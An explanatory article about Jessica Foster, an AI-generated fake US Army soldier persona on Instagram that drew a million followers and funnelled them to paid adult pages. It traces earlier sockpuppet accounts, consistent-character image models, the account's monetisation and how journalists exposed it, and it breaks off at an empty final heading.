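# Jessica Foster, the AI-generated soldier with a million Instagram followers

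## AI-generated people on social media before Jessica Foster

Jessica Foster was an invented US Army soldier. An unknown person began posting AI-generated pictures and videos of her on Instagram at Thanksgiving 2025, often showing her beside Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and other leaders. The account gained more than a million followers in under four months and linked to paid adult sites. Instagram then removed it for breaking the platform's rules, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (22 March 2026).

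All this happened during Trump's second presidential term, which began in January 2025. His supporters' movement is known by his slogan "Make America Great Again", or MAGA. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, a Washington Post story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that one Foster post showed her with Trump on an airport tarmac on the first day of the strikes. In October, *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) described a trade in patriotic videos that the war was still fueling. The midterm elections in November decided control of Congress.

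### Virtual influencers, AI personas and deepfakes

A virtual influencer is a computer-made character with a social media following, usually presented openly as artificial. The idea is older than social media. In 1995 the Japanese talent agency Horipro launched Kyoko Date, a computer-animated pop singer who failed commercially, partly because she moved unnaturally.

The best-known example on Instagram is Lil Miquela. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou, of the Los Angeles startup Brud, introduced her in April 2016 as a 19-year-old Brazilian-American "robot". Her makers used the kind of computer graphics seen in films, years before generative AI (software that produces new pictures, video or text on request) could have created her. She passed a million followers within two years, appeared in campaigns for Prada and Calvin Klein, and signed with a Hollywood talent agency in 2020. Rumours circulated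 that she was really a British model, Emily Bador, and Brud's role became public only in April 2018, after a second Brud character had supposedly "hacked" her account.

Aitana López came later and resembles Foster more closely. The Clueless, a Spanish agency founded by the designer Rubén Cruz, made her with generative AI, and the press discovered her in November 2023. Cruz says that real models and influencers kept disrupting his clients' campaigns, and that the agency wanted one it fully controlled. She reportedly brings in thousands of euros a month from brands and from Fanvue, a subscription site where users pay for a creator's locked content and messages. The agency shows her on its website as one of its projects.

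An AI persona is an invented person whose pictures, videos or words someone makes with generative AI and posts in that person's name. López is one, and her makers acknowledge creating her. Foster's operator (the real person or group running the account) presented her as a living soldier and put no AI label on the profile. The cases differ mainly in what followers were told, since both personas are young women with large Instagram followings and Fanvue pages.

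A deepfake, by contrast, is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they never did. In January 2026 the White House released a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing during her arrest. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that photographs and video of the event show her face mostly impassive. Such pictures can also be hard to check. When reporters for The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about this one, its first answer was that the picture carried technical markers of Google's own AI, and its second was that it was an authentic photograph.

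Foster's pictures mix the two categories. The one on the tarmac shows an invented woman next to a deepfake of the real president.

### Accounts built on stolen photographs

For years, people usually created false identities of this sort without AI, by taking a real woman's photographs and adding their own text.

In 2023 a Twitter account in the name of Erica Marsh, supposedly a former field organiser for Joe Biden, drew 130,000 followers with left-wing posts so extreme that conservatives held them up as typical of liberals. One tweet, which claimed that no Black person could succeed in a merit-based system, got more than 27 million views, according to *How a real Trump supporter unknowingly became the face of a fake* (Rosales and Timm-Garcia), a report that CNN (2023) featured on air. Matt Gaetz, then a Republican congressman, replied publicly to the tweet. *Twitter suspends ‘rage-baiting’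 leftist Erica Marsh account amid claims it’s fake* (Rissman, 2023) calls the practice rage-baiting, which means posting material to anger people so that they reply and share it. Twitter suspended the account that July, reportedly after the Washington Post asked about it.

The face in Marsh's pictures belonged to Courtney Ballesteros, a 26-year-old mother of two in Florida who had voted for Trump. She remembered taking the pictures nearly ten years earlier, outside her church and in her grandmother's yard, and had posted them on a public Facebook page. Many people had guessed that AI produced the face, and The Hill's *Twitter suspends viral ‘Erica Marsh’ account* mentions an expert who saw possible signs of digital manipulation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence of it. It remains unknown who ran the account or why. Darren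 Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Rosales and Timm-Garcia that the possibilities ranged from marketing to a foreign state's campaign.

By the following summer the method was in use on a larger scale, and for the other side. *‘My identity is stolen’*, a CNN investigation by Polglase, Munsi and colleagues with the non-profit Centre for Information Resilience, identified 56 profiles on X (formerly Twitter) that appeared to belong to one coordinated campaign for Trump. All used pictures of attractive young women, and 17 of the women were real Europeans, mostly fashion and beauty influencers, who did not know their pictures were being used. "Luna", a Trump supporter from Wisconsin with nearly 30,000 followers, used pictures of Debbie Nederlof, an optician and single mother in Trier, Germany. On 29 July 2024 Luna's operator posted one of Nederlof's beach selfies and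 asked readers to reply with a flag emoji if they would support Trump as president forever. About 54,000 people saw the post.

The operators also edited Trump slogans onto plain clothing. Strick's report for the Centre, *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts*, describes a red cap on "Eva", whose photographs came from a Danish influencer. The picture was a selfie, so any lettering should have read backwards, but the added "MAGA" read the right way round. Some operators accused other accounts of stealing "their" photographs. Strick could not establish whether the motive was political or financial, and the CNN team found no sign that Trump's campaign was involved. X took down most of the accounts around the time the two reports appeared, in late August, according to The Star's *Pro-Trump X accounts use stolen photos of European influencers* (2024).

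Using stolen photographs has practical drawbacks. The supply is limited to the victim's own pictures. A reverse image search can lead back to her, and so can her friends, as happened to Ballesteros. She may also try to get the fake profiles removed, although Nederlof told CNN that platforms usually said her proof was insufficient. She said she had succeeded only once, when a photographer threatened to sue over copyright. Scenes that never happened, such as a Danish influencer with Trump on a runway, also have to be edited together. Emily Horne, a former head of policy communications at Twitter, told Polglase and colleagues that manipulating individual images at that level was difficult to automate and to keep up indefinitely.

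AI-generated faces had already begun to solve part of this problem. A few of the 56 accounts seem to have used them. In November 2024, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* examined a network of invented people in which several accounts may also have used AI-generated faces. One man in the network wore a T-shirt reading "TRUIP". But a profile picture requires only one image, while portraying a soldier's daily life requires dozens of the same woman.

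### How image models came to keep one face

Most text-to-image systems of the early 2020s were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until the image fits a written prompt. Each new request starts from new noise. *ConsiStyle* (2025) notes that these models typically generate each image independently, with nothing to carry a person over from one to the next. Because many women fit the description "a blonde soldier with blue eyes", ten requests with that prompt will produce ten different women.

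Celebrities were the exception. *CharacterFactory* (2024) explains that a model could produce the same recognisable face whenever a celebrity's name appeared in a prompt, because the captions on its training pictures contained many famous names. In pictures of an invented woman with a president, the president's face was therefore easier to keep consistent than the woman's.

An early remedy was to retrain the model. *DreamBooth* (2022) takes three to five pictures of one subject and adjusts the model until a unique identifier in the prompt produces that subject. A variant called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computation because it trains a small set of extra parameters for each subject. Both methods suit a real person who has been photographed. An invented woman has no photographs, and the model cannot generate five matching ones, which is the problem retraining was meant to fix.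 *CharacterFactory* works around this by generating one picture first and treating it as the original.

According to *Training-Free Consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), retraining methods tended either to copy the single training picture or to lose the likeness, and a LoRA version often neglected one or both subjects when prompted for two particular subjects in one scene. Retraining also requires a model whose parameters the user can change, which rules out most commercial services. A stable face was still possible, as with Aitana López in 2023, but a design agency and a dedicated team worked on her.

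In 2025 the work moved from retraining to simply showing the model a picture. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, a June paper from the company Black Forest Labs, still called it an open problem to keep a character's appearance accurate over several edits, and offered a model that did so much better. In their notation the model learns

p(x | y, c)

that is, the probability of a new picture x given a reference picture y and a written instruction c. Older text-to-image models had only c to go on. The steps are roughly these:

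1. An encoder converts the reference picture into a sequence of tokens, small blocks of numbers that stand for parts of the image.
2. The software joins this sequence to the tokens of the picture still to be made, with a marker in the position data that keeps the two apart.
3. The network turns noise into the new picture while processing both sequences together, so that details of the reference face can shape the result.
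4. The user can feed the finished picture back in as the next reference.

The developers trained the network on millions of related image pairs, and users don't have to train anything themselves. In one of the developers' demonstrations, the network starts from a single photograph of a woman whose face is partly covered. It generates a clear view of her face, then a selfie of her in the streets of Freiburg, then the same street under snow. Each picture takes three to five seconds.

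Google brought much the same ability to a mass audience on 26 August 2025. *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* (Fortin, Vernade et al., 2025) described consistent characters as a "fundamental challenge" in image generation and presented a model that could place one character in different settings and merge several pictures into one. Google Cloud advertised it to businesses as a way to avoid "time-consuming fine-tuning", the retraining described above. Developers paid about four cents an image. Ordinary users got the model the same day in the Gemini app, where they could also combine photos, according to *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing* (Raisinghani, 2025).

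With tools like these, a person can generate a picture of a woman once and supply it with every new request. They can also add a public figure to the scene by name or with a second photograph, if the service permits it. In November 2025, Gizmodo explained that viral pictures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in humble apartments and McDonald's parking lots were AI-made. Foster's first video appeared that month.

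In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested current systems on about 300 people and found that they can still change a person's face, especially after repeated edits, when the person is small in the frame, or when several people share it. Their company, Phota Labs, sells a product meant to fix this, and it did well in the test. The standard is lower for an invented person. Ren and colleagues had people who knew the subjects judge the likeness, because strangers miss the subtle features that distinguish a face. Nobody has ever met Jessica Foster, so her face only had to look the same to people scrolling past it.

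The tool her operator used is unknown. The experts the Washington Post consulted thought it was probably an AI image generator, but did not name one. Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, a video-advocacy group that researches deepfakes, told the paper that recent advances had made it easier to show the same fake character repeatedly and to place her beside real public figures. The timing fits the release of the new reference-picture models, but a patient operator could have used the older methods.

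### From the feed to the paid site

A social media feed is a ranked list. For each user, the platform's software collects posts that it could show, estimates how likely that user is to respond to each, and puts the highest scores at the top. The responses that count are likes, comments, shares and repeat viewing, together called engagement. In simplified form the score of a post is a weighted sum,

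score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

where each P is an estimated probability and each w is the importance that the platform attaches to that response. Real systems use many more signals, and the platforms change the weights. But nothing in the sum depends on whether the person in the picture exists. A post that does well with its first viewers goes out to more, including people who have never followed the account.

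The habits of the older fake accounts make sense as ways to get engagement. Even a flag emoji or an angry reply to Erica Marsh counts as a comment. The operators of the 2024 accounts asked outright for likes and reposts, and circulated "Trump trains", lists of usernames for supporters to follow. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers within two or three months. At least 15 had paid for X's blue tick, which, Strick notes, moves a subscriber's replies up the page and lets the holder apply for a share of advertising revenue. The choice of young women was also deliberate. Horne told CNN that pictures of women tend to get more engagement from some of the audiences for such material, particularly young, disaffected men. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Washington Post that a political sheen also helps AI-generated women reach people's news feeds.

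The operators of such accounts usually make money through what marketers call a funnel. Free posts attract a large audience, a link on the profile leads to a subscription site, and a small fraction of followers pay there for more explicit pictures or private messages. If an account has 100,000 followers and one in a thousand pays ten dollars a month, the operator takes in a thousand dollars a month, less the site's cut, and because the pictures are generated, there is no model, photographer or location to pay for. Human creators have long sold their work the same way on OnlyFans, the best-known of these sites. But OnlyFans requires every creator to be a verified human adult, so the operator of an AI persona has to get round the rule or go elsewhere. Fanvue, the smaller competitor where Aitana López has her page, accepts AI-generated models and labels them.

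## What the Jessica Foster account posted, how it grew and how it earned money

Foster's first Instagram post, on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, was a video of a blue-eyed woman in a tight shirt sitting under an American flag. The caption, as quoted by The Daily Beast, began "If you are a straight guy that like a American army girl" and continued with an instruction to stop scrolling and leave a red heart. Viewers filled the comments with hearts. Foster's operator asked only for a comment in that post, but later sold through both OnlyFans and Fanvue.

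### Barracks, presidents and the news

More than 50 photos and videos followed over the next sixteen weeks, according to the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many purported to show Foster's ordinary life in the Army. She posed on a bunk, in the desert in camouflage and with an F-22 fighter jet, and had pillow fights with other women soldiers. A February video of her in a helmet and tactical vest had the caption "Best job in the world". The profile had galleries with names such as "training" and "dailyarmy", as a real recruit's might. Diaz (2026), in the Fast Company article *The most popular MAGA influencer you’ve never heard of*, credits much of the account's success to these glimpses of daily life, which gave followers a story to keep up with.

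The story was sexual from early on. In one of the first posts, Foster claimed that her "body count", slang for the number of people someone has slept with, had gone from zero to 28 since she joined the military. The Daily Beast counted seven posts that displayed her feet prominently, and in one picture she sat shoeless in an office. The account's paid page sold foot content.

Unlike an ordinary pin-up page, the account showed Foster with famous people. By The Daily Beast's count, she "met" Trump at least six times in the first months of 2026. She took selfies with Trump and Putin, and with Trump and Zelensky. A caption addressed to Zelensky included "please wear a suit next time", a joke Trump's supporters would recognise about the fuss over his clothes at his Oval Office visit in February 2025. Foster also appeared with Melania Trump and, in the Oval Office, with the footballer Cristiano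 Ronaldo.

Many of the posts were based on something already in the news or on the calendar. The dates below are for the real events because exact dates are public for only a few of the posts.

| Real event | What the operator posted |
|---|---|
| US forces capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, January 2026 | Foster in uniform, holding the captive Maduro |
| Trump presses his claim to Greenland, January 2026 | Foster and fellow soldiers invading Greenland |
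| The Super Bowl in California, 8 February | Foster at the game |
| Valentine's Day, 14 February | Trump giving Foster red roses in the Oval Office |
| Trump's new Board of Peace, a body meant to mediate the Gaza conflict, early 2026 | Foster giving a speech at its conference |
| First US strikes on Iran, 28 February | Foster and Trump on an airport tarmac |
| Inter Miami, Lionel Messi's football club, visits the White House, 5 March | Foster at the reception with Trump and Messi |
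| The war with Iran, March | Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz, 18 March |

The operator made fake pictures of Inter Miami's White House visit within six days of the event. New Lines Magazine's *Despite the Trophies, Messi Will Never Mean What Maradona Does for Argentines* dates the real visit to 5 March, and by 11 March Diaz was describing both the pictures and a wave of press coverage about them. Someone with an image generator can make such a scene after seeing the day's news, without the White House access a photographer would need to pose a model there.

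Speed mattered much more than accuracy. The Super Bowl picture showed the Kansas City Chiefs, who had missed the playoffs, and the post of Foster's speech at the Board of Peace conference misnamed it the "Border of Peace". That post was still the second most liked on the page. Sam Gregory of Witness told the Post that there are any number of beautiful women online, real and unreal, but that one so close to power and to the big events of the day "has a different cachet". People are also already searching for and arguing about news stories, so an operator who posts about them can reach that audience for free.

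Other operators used the same method. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes an AI persona called @ayannasoblack. On 8 December 2025 her operator posted a picture of her in a gym with the actor Dwayne "The Rock" Johnson, which got over 525,000 likes. Four days later, a set of three pictures with the wrestler John Cena got more than 3.2 million. She was one of half a dozen such personas, which had about a million followers in total. All but one had a Fanvue page.

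In January, 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* described cruder versions, in which AI personas appeared in bed with LeBron James, the streamer iShowSpeed and Maduro. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) then reported ten more accounts, with nearly three million followers in total, in Indicator's weekly newsletter, *Briefing*. These included Foster's account and those of two invented policewomen, @copgirlpiper and @copgirlmira, shown with Leonardo DiCaprio and Trump.

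Nothing published links these accounts to a single operator. The overlap in celebrities and paid sites could just as well come from people copying what worked. Foster's operator set the pictures in the Oval Office instead of the gym and the bedroom, which attracted a political following and provided new subjects whenever Trump did something.

### A million followers in under four months

Reports disagree about when the account began. Diaz says the profile went live on 14 December 2025, and Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* repeats that date, citing him. The Washington Post dates the first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November, and The Daily Beast also has the account posting in November. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, noticed the conflict and chose 27 November in *Incident 1422* (2026), because its rules date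 an incident from the first harm.

The November date is better supported. Two outlets describe the first post and its caption, and one ties it to Thanksgiving, while Diaz does not explain where the December date comes from. If the account had a million followers by 11 March, when Diaz's article appeared, it had gained an average of about 9,600 a day since Thanksgiving, or about 11,500 a day since 14 December. Daily growth was surely less even than these averages suggest. No outlet has published weekly follower counts, so there is no way to tell which pictures attracted followers.

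The different follower totals are easier to reconcile, because they are consistent with the account passing a million around the second week of March. Early reports said "nearly" a million, reports on 11 and 13 March said a million, and the Post said more than a million on 20 March.

Instagram users left more than 100,000 comments on the account's 50-odd posts, an average of close to 2,000 each. The first video asked for hearts, which may have inflated the total.

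News outlets disagree about how many likes the account's photos received. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* says that some got more than 30,000. The Daily Beast reports hundreds of thousands on each fake photo, while La Sicilia says likes were "in the hundreds of thousands" but doesn't make clear whether that means per post or in total. If every photo had drawn 200,000 likes, NDTV would have had no reason to single out 30,000 as a high number. A few very popular posts among many ordinary ones would explain most of the gap, since the John Cena pictures show how much more popular a single post can be than the rest of an account. But none of these outlets gives counts for individual posts, and the claim that each photo drew hundreds of thousands of likes should be treated with caution.

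### The Messi pictures and the Spanish-language press

Foster first drew wide press coverage outside the United States. Diaz says he had not heard of her until he saw her in the Spanish sports media, which had picked up the fake pictures of the Inter Miami reception. The story then spread from sports pages in Spain and Latin America to television and general newspapers such as 20 Minutos. Diaz writes that no major American outlet had mentioned her at that point. The Daily Beast later credited both Fast Company and Marca, Spain's leading sports daily, with the discovery.

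At least two of these reports identified the soldier as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database keeps translations of their headlines and openings. Telecinco, a television channel, introduced her as a young soldier with nearly a million followers and a close relationship to Trump, then told readers that she was an AI-generated character. Reason Why, a marketing news site, described the business model in its headline, calling her an AI influencer "who puts political propaganda at the service of OnlyFans". It said she had a million followers and mentioned pictures with Messi and with Speed, the streamer who also appeared in the bedroom pictures of other AI personas.

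Most of the account's million followers probably arrived before the football press noticed it, so Messi's large following is unlikely to explain the total. The visit took place on 5 March, and Telecinco was already reporting an account with nearly a million followers. The football coverage may have pushed the account past a million. It also led Diaz to the account, and his article brought the story to English-language readers. Indicator seems to have found the account separately, through its search for accounts that used fake celebrity pictures.

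### From the profile link to the paid page

The Instagram bio read "america first", with a helmet and a flag. The next line read "yes i have one", with a hand pointing down at a link. "One" referred to an OnlyFans page under the name "jessicanextdoor".

Subscribing to Foster's OnlyFans page was free, a common arrangement that the site's payment card requirement helps to explain. OnlyFans told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in a submission that account holders must enter card details before they can view any photo or video, even if the creator does not charge for it. A man who followed Foster's link to look at free pictures would therefore already have given the site his card details, and tipping would then have taken little extra effort.

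The page mainly offered pictures of feet. Diaz reports that tips could pass $100 on a single post. The Daily Beast, citing the same article, overstated this as hundreds of dollars per post. The page also listed Foster as 2.9 miles away from every subscriber, wherever they were. Its bio called her a "public servant by day, troublemaker by night" and promised a reply to every message, but asked subscribers to be patient because she was not a robot. Replies were apparently reserved for subscribers, since one follower on Instagram had asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?"

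Craig Silverman of Indicator subscribed to the OnlyFans account and found photos that seemed to show a real woman, always with her face hidden. The Instagram account had given no hint of this. OnlyFans told him that the account belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. If the woman is real, the operation attracted followers with an AI-generated face on Instagram and made money from cropped, anonymous photos of her body.

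The arrangement makes sense given the site's rules. According to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*, creators may post AI-made or AI-altered material only if it clearly features the verified creator and is clearly labelled, and the tag "#ai" is enough. AI Creator Ops, a guide for people who run AI personas, found similar wording in the site's help pages and terms in May 2026. A real woman may therefore alter her own pictures with AI but may not sell pictures of somebody who does not exist. Diaz concluded that the whole Foster operation broke the terms, which is clearly right if the pictures on the page were AI-generated. If they were unaltered photographs of the verified woman, they would have complied with the AI rule, and the deception would have been the use of Foster's name and face to attract customers.

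OnlyFans nevertheless closed the page between Silverman's report of 13 March and the Post's of 20 March. A spokesperson told the Post that the page had broken the site's rules, which require every creator to be a verified human adult. NDTV reported that the site removed the page because its creator had not been verified, which contradicts what OnlyFans had told Silverman a week earlier. The Post's wording is less specific and is compatible with the earlier statement, since OnlyFans may have checked a real person's documents and then decided that "Jessica Foster" was not that person. The company's first answer may also have been wrong. OnlyFans has not publicly explained the difference.

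The operator then pointed the Instagram link to Fanvue. The username and most of the bio stayed the same, but the location was now Fort Bragg, the North Carolina base that houses the Army's Special Operations Command. The page invited visitors to subscribe for "special stuff" and got more than 10,000 likes within days.

Fanvue's policy, *AI Generated Content*, says that the company "welcomes and embraces" AI-generated media within certain limits. Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI* tells customers that AI creators pass the same verification as human ones and carry an AI tag at the bottom of their bio. Foster's page had a label describing the content as "generated or enhanced", and it also included the line about not being a robot.

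AI Creator Ops summarises Fanvue's rules as forbidding AI media of any real person other than the account's owner, along with harmful or misleading AI media. Foster's pictures with Trump, Putin and Messi would have broken those rules, but the operator did not need to post them on Fanvue because they had already attracted followers on Instagram. A subscription site that polices only its own pages never has to check the posts elsewhere that bring in subscribers. Instagram removed the profile on 19 March, so its link to Fanvue can have been live for only about a week.

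### How little a large account needs to sell

Nobody outside the operation knows what it earned. The only published figure is the $100 or so in tips on some posts, and neither OnlyFans nor Fanvue has released sales data. The calculation below shows how many customers such an account needs. It is hypothetical, and only the follower count and the site's cut come from Foster's account.

monthly income = followers × share who pay × monthly payment × (1 − site's cut)

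Take a million followers and keep the earlier assumption that one in a thousand pays $10 a month. Both sites keep 20 percent, according to ConductAtlas' *OnlyFans Terms of Service* for OnlyFans and AI Creator Ops for Fanvue. That gives

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $10 × 0.8 = $8,000 a month.

If one in ten thousand followers pays, the result is $800, and if one in a hundred pays, it is $80,000. For a free-to-join page like Foster's on OnlyFans, the $10 is what an average paying customer spends on tips and locked posts.

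The tips suggest earnings nearer the low end. One post a day with $100 in tips would bring in $3,000 a month, or $2,400 after the site's cut. But that leaves out sales in private messages, which outsiders cannot see and where an operator can ask for much more than a tip.

The account probably cost very little to run. Google charged developers four cents an image in 2025. At that price, an operator who threw away 99 attempts for every picture kept could fill a feed of 50 pictures for $200. Video costs more, and Foster's operator may have used a different tool. At $8 per customer after the site's cut, 25 customers, or one in every 40,000 followers, would cover the $200 in one month.

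An account with a large following can cover its costs even if only one follower in 40,000 pays. The other 39,999 may be bots, people who follow for the joke, or sincere admirers who will never enter a card number. They cost the operator nothing, and their likes and comments help Instagram's software find the one who will pay. The follower count is also a poor guide to income, since the share who pay could differ a hundredfold between two accounts of the same size.

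### What is known about the operator

The operator never answered the Post's questions. After the paper sent them, the account posted a new picture of Foster wearing heels on a warship in the Strait of Hormuz.

The best lead on who ran the account is its verified OnlyFans creator. Silverman inferred from OnlyFans' answer that a real woman was apparently behind the account. That is the simplest reading, but an identity check establishes only that somebody showed the site valid documents. The woman in the photographs could be the operator, a partner or a hired model, and someone else could have generated the Instagram pictures. La Sicilia draws the safer conclusion that a human must have run the account, since it took tips on OnlyFans.

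The account's mistakes are weak evidence that its creator is not American, and they are not enough to identify a country. "A American army girl" and "guy that like" may come from someone whose first language is not English, and an American football fan would be unlikely to put the Chiefs in that Super Bowl. But many native speakers write careless captions, and an image generator could have added the wrong team by itself.

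People have guessed that the account's motive was either influence or money. An Air Force veteran on Reddit's military forum called it a psychological operation ("Psyops gonna psyop") but offered no evidence. Kat Tenbarge, a journalist speaking on the left-leaning YouTube channel Courier, called the content "sort of propaganda" for Trump and the military that also objectified women who serve. The commentator Ara Rubyan, whom Diaz describes as a conservative, considered the patriotic soldier ultimately a clever way to sell foot content.

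The operator's actions fit Rubyan's reading better. The first caption addressed straight men who like women in uniform and did not mention Trump. The profile linked to a page that took payment, and when one site closed that page, the operator quickly found another. Someone interested only in persuasion would have had little reason to do this. Tenbarge's point still holds, because pictures can make a president and his wars look good whatever their maker wanted. Joan Donovan, the Boston University researcher, thought the account's purpose might also change, telling the Post that selling feet pictures might not be Foster's "final form". An operator with a million followers could switch from selling pictures to spreading wartime talking points. Instagram removed the account before it became clear whether that would happen.

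No later report appears to have named the person behind the account. The AI Incident Database lists "unknown social media account operators". *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026), an April article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes the account but names no one behind it. It quotes Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, as saying that economic motives drive many accounts of this kind. If both subscription sites followed their own procedures, each has identity documents on file for whoever opened the Foster page. Fanvue declined to tell the Post anything about the account.

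## How the account was exposed, removed and copied

People worked out that Jessica Foster was invented even though they didn't know who ran her account. Diaz credits military veterans and commenters on Free Republic, a conservative discussion forum, with spotting a mistake on her combat uniform. He does not date their posts, but they appeared before his article of 11 March 2026. The account still passed a million followers, even though some Instagram users also pointed out in comments that she was AI, according to the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

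### Two weeks in March

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 5 March | Spanish-language media cover the fake Messi pictures, and Telecinco and Reason Why identify Foster as AI-generated |
| 11 March | Fast Company publishes Diaz's article |
| 13 March | Indicator discloses that it has sent Meta, Instagram's owner, a list of ten accounts that includes Foster's |
| 17 March | Euronews publishes an article about her |
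| 18 March | After the Washington Post asks for comment, the operator posts the warship picture |
| 19 March | Instagram removes the account |
| 19 or 20 March | The Post publishes its article |

Diaz wrote on Wednesday 11 March that he had come across the Spanish coverage "last week", so the first reports must have appeared within about three days of Inter Miami's reception.

The dates of the Post's article and the account's removal are harder to establish. The Post wrote that the warship picture was posted "on Wednesday", so it finished the article on 18 March at the earliest. Political Wire's *MAGA Swoons Over AI Generated Dream Girl* (2026) had quoted the article by 6:39 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 20 March. Only La Sicilia gives a day for the removal, Thursday 19 March. Apart from that date, the evidence shows only that the account disappeared between 18 March, when its operator last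 posted, and 22 March, when La Sicilia described it as gone.

The Post published its article and Instagram removed the account at most a day or so apart, and it is unclear which happened first. The text in The Philadelphia Inquirer treats the account as still online and says that Meta had not responded. If the Post had known about the removal, it would have put that near the top. It probably finished the article before the removal, but could have published it just before or just after.

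### Errors in the pictures

No outlet seems to have based its case on a forensic test of the image files, and such a test might not have helped much. In the newsletter that discussed Foster, Silverman and Mantzarlis warn that forensic software works best on high-quality files and is poorly suited to pictures downloaded from social media. They cite a group that ran screenshots of an Instagram post through such software that March and wrongly accused the New York Times of publishing a fabricated photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The first post in the group's thread got more than 600,000 views.

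The evidence against Foster consisted of details that anyone could see or look up. Some were visual errors. The Daily Beast noticed incorrect American flags, including the one behind her in the first video. These flags are among the few clues in the case that point directly to AI. A camera records an ordinary flag correctly, so a malformed one is good evidence that software made or altered the picture.

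Foster's clothes are weaker evidence that she is AI-generated. The Daily Beast called some of her Army casual wear bizarre, and La Sicilia mentions high heels in operational settings. These details make it unlikely that she is a soldier on duty, but a real model could wear heels on a ship or a strange uniform from a costume shop.

### Errors of fact

Most of the famous clues were mistakes about the world that the software had drawn perfectly well.

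The best-known clue is the name tape, the strip on a US Army combat uniform that carries the soldier's last name. Foster's read "JESSICA" in the picture of her holding the captive Nicolás Maduro, as the Post found. Diaz calls the tape the "smoking gun". It does show that she wasn't a soldier in regulation uniform, but it doesn't prove that she was AI-generated, because anyone can order a tape with a first name on it.

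The badges contradicted one another. The Post reported that the insignia on Foster's combat and service uniforms suggested that she was a staff sergeant, a graduate of Ranger School or a one-star general. A sergeant or a general might have passed Ranger School, a demanding Army leadership course. But a staff sergeant is an enlisted soldier and a one-star general is a senior officer with decades of service, and nobody moves between the two in four months. This clue is stronger than the name tape because it holds across several pictures. The tools that keep a face the same from one image to the next don't necessarily keep a badge the same, particularly if the operator doesn't know what the badge means.

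The "Border of Peace Conference" is weaker evidence that the account was fake. If the words appeared only in a caption, they show that its writer was careless about the name of Trump's Board of Peace, a mistake real people often make. If they appeared on a banner or lectern, they would be much stronger evidence, since the organisers of a real conference would have noticed the error.

The Super Bowl picture is the clearest case of a scene that cannot have happened, because the Kansas City Chiefs did not play in that game, as anyone can check. This does not establish how the operator made the picture, since someone could have pasted a real woman into an old photograph of the Chiefs.

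### Missing history

An Army spokeswoman told the Post that officials could find no records of Foster. NDTV reported more broadly that the Army had no record of "anyone by that name", although Jessica Foster is an ordinary American name that a real soldier could easily have. The narrower statement is enough to refute the account's story if the woman was using her own name. But a real soldier with an adult page might well use a false one, so the missing record does not by itself prove that she was computer-generated.

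A real person in her position would also have left other traces. Photographers cover the president's meetings, and their pictures would have shown a soldier who kept turning up. For example, Atlas News' *V005-EEUU TRUMP RECIBE A MESSI EN CASA BLANCA* (2026), a video report on the Inter Miami reception, shows Trump shaking hands with players. Anyone could compare Foster's picture with footage like this. No classmates, relatives or former comrades seem to have recognised her either, whereas friends recognised Courtney Ballesteros in the "Erica Marsh" pictures.

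Sam Gregory of Witness gave the Post this summary of the evidence: "no provenance to the images, no history around her, visible glitches". Provenance data is information in a file that records how it was made. Its absence is the weakest of his three points, since most genuine pictures on social media have none that a viewer can see. The missing history is the strongest, because no real woman could have met several world leaders in four months without anyone else photographing her. Either of the other two clues has an innocent explanation on its own.

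### Which clues will last

Visual errors in AI-generated images are already disappearing. In June 2025 the National Guard's *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025) warned the public about "Bob", a fake guardsman in a series of online videos. Bob's name tape carried his first name instead of a surname, and his uniform had gibberish in place of "U.S. Army". His rank appeared as the text "E-6", which is a pay grade, and in one video he ate a burrito through a mask. Foster's name tape was legible in a picture of an event from January 2026, but whoever made the picture had also used her first name.

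Better image models will not necessarily prevent that kind of error, because a model that follows instructions well will print whatever name the operator asks for. An operator could easily prevent it by checking facts before posting. Looking up who played in the Super Bowl takes a few seconds, and a chatbot could check each picture for mistakes in uniform and insignia. Errors of fact will last as long as operators are careless, and Foster's operator got a million followers despite making them.

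A missing history will remain a sign of a fake longer than the other clues, because other people keep the records. An image generator can't add a name to the Army's personnel files or put a woman into footage that a news agency has already distributed. An operator can invent some background, for example by running accounts for imaginary comrades, but must keep each addition consistent with the rest.

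The easier way to avoid exposure is to claim less. Foster was simple to check because she said she had met presidents. If her operator had presented her as a private at an unnamed base who had never met anyone famous, journalists would have had little to look up, and the Army could not have searched for a soldier known only by a first name. But the operator would also have lost much of the audience attracted by her supposed meetings with famous people.

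### What Meta said about the removal

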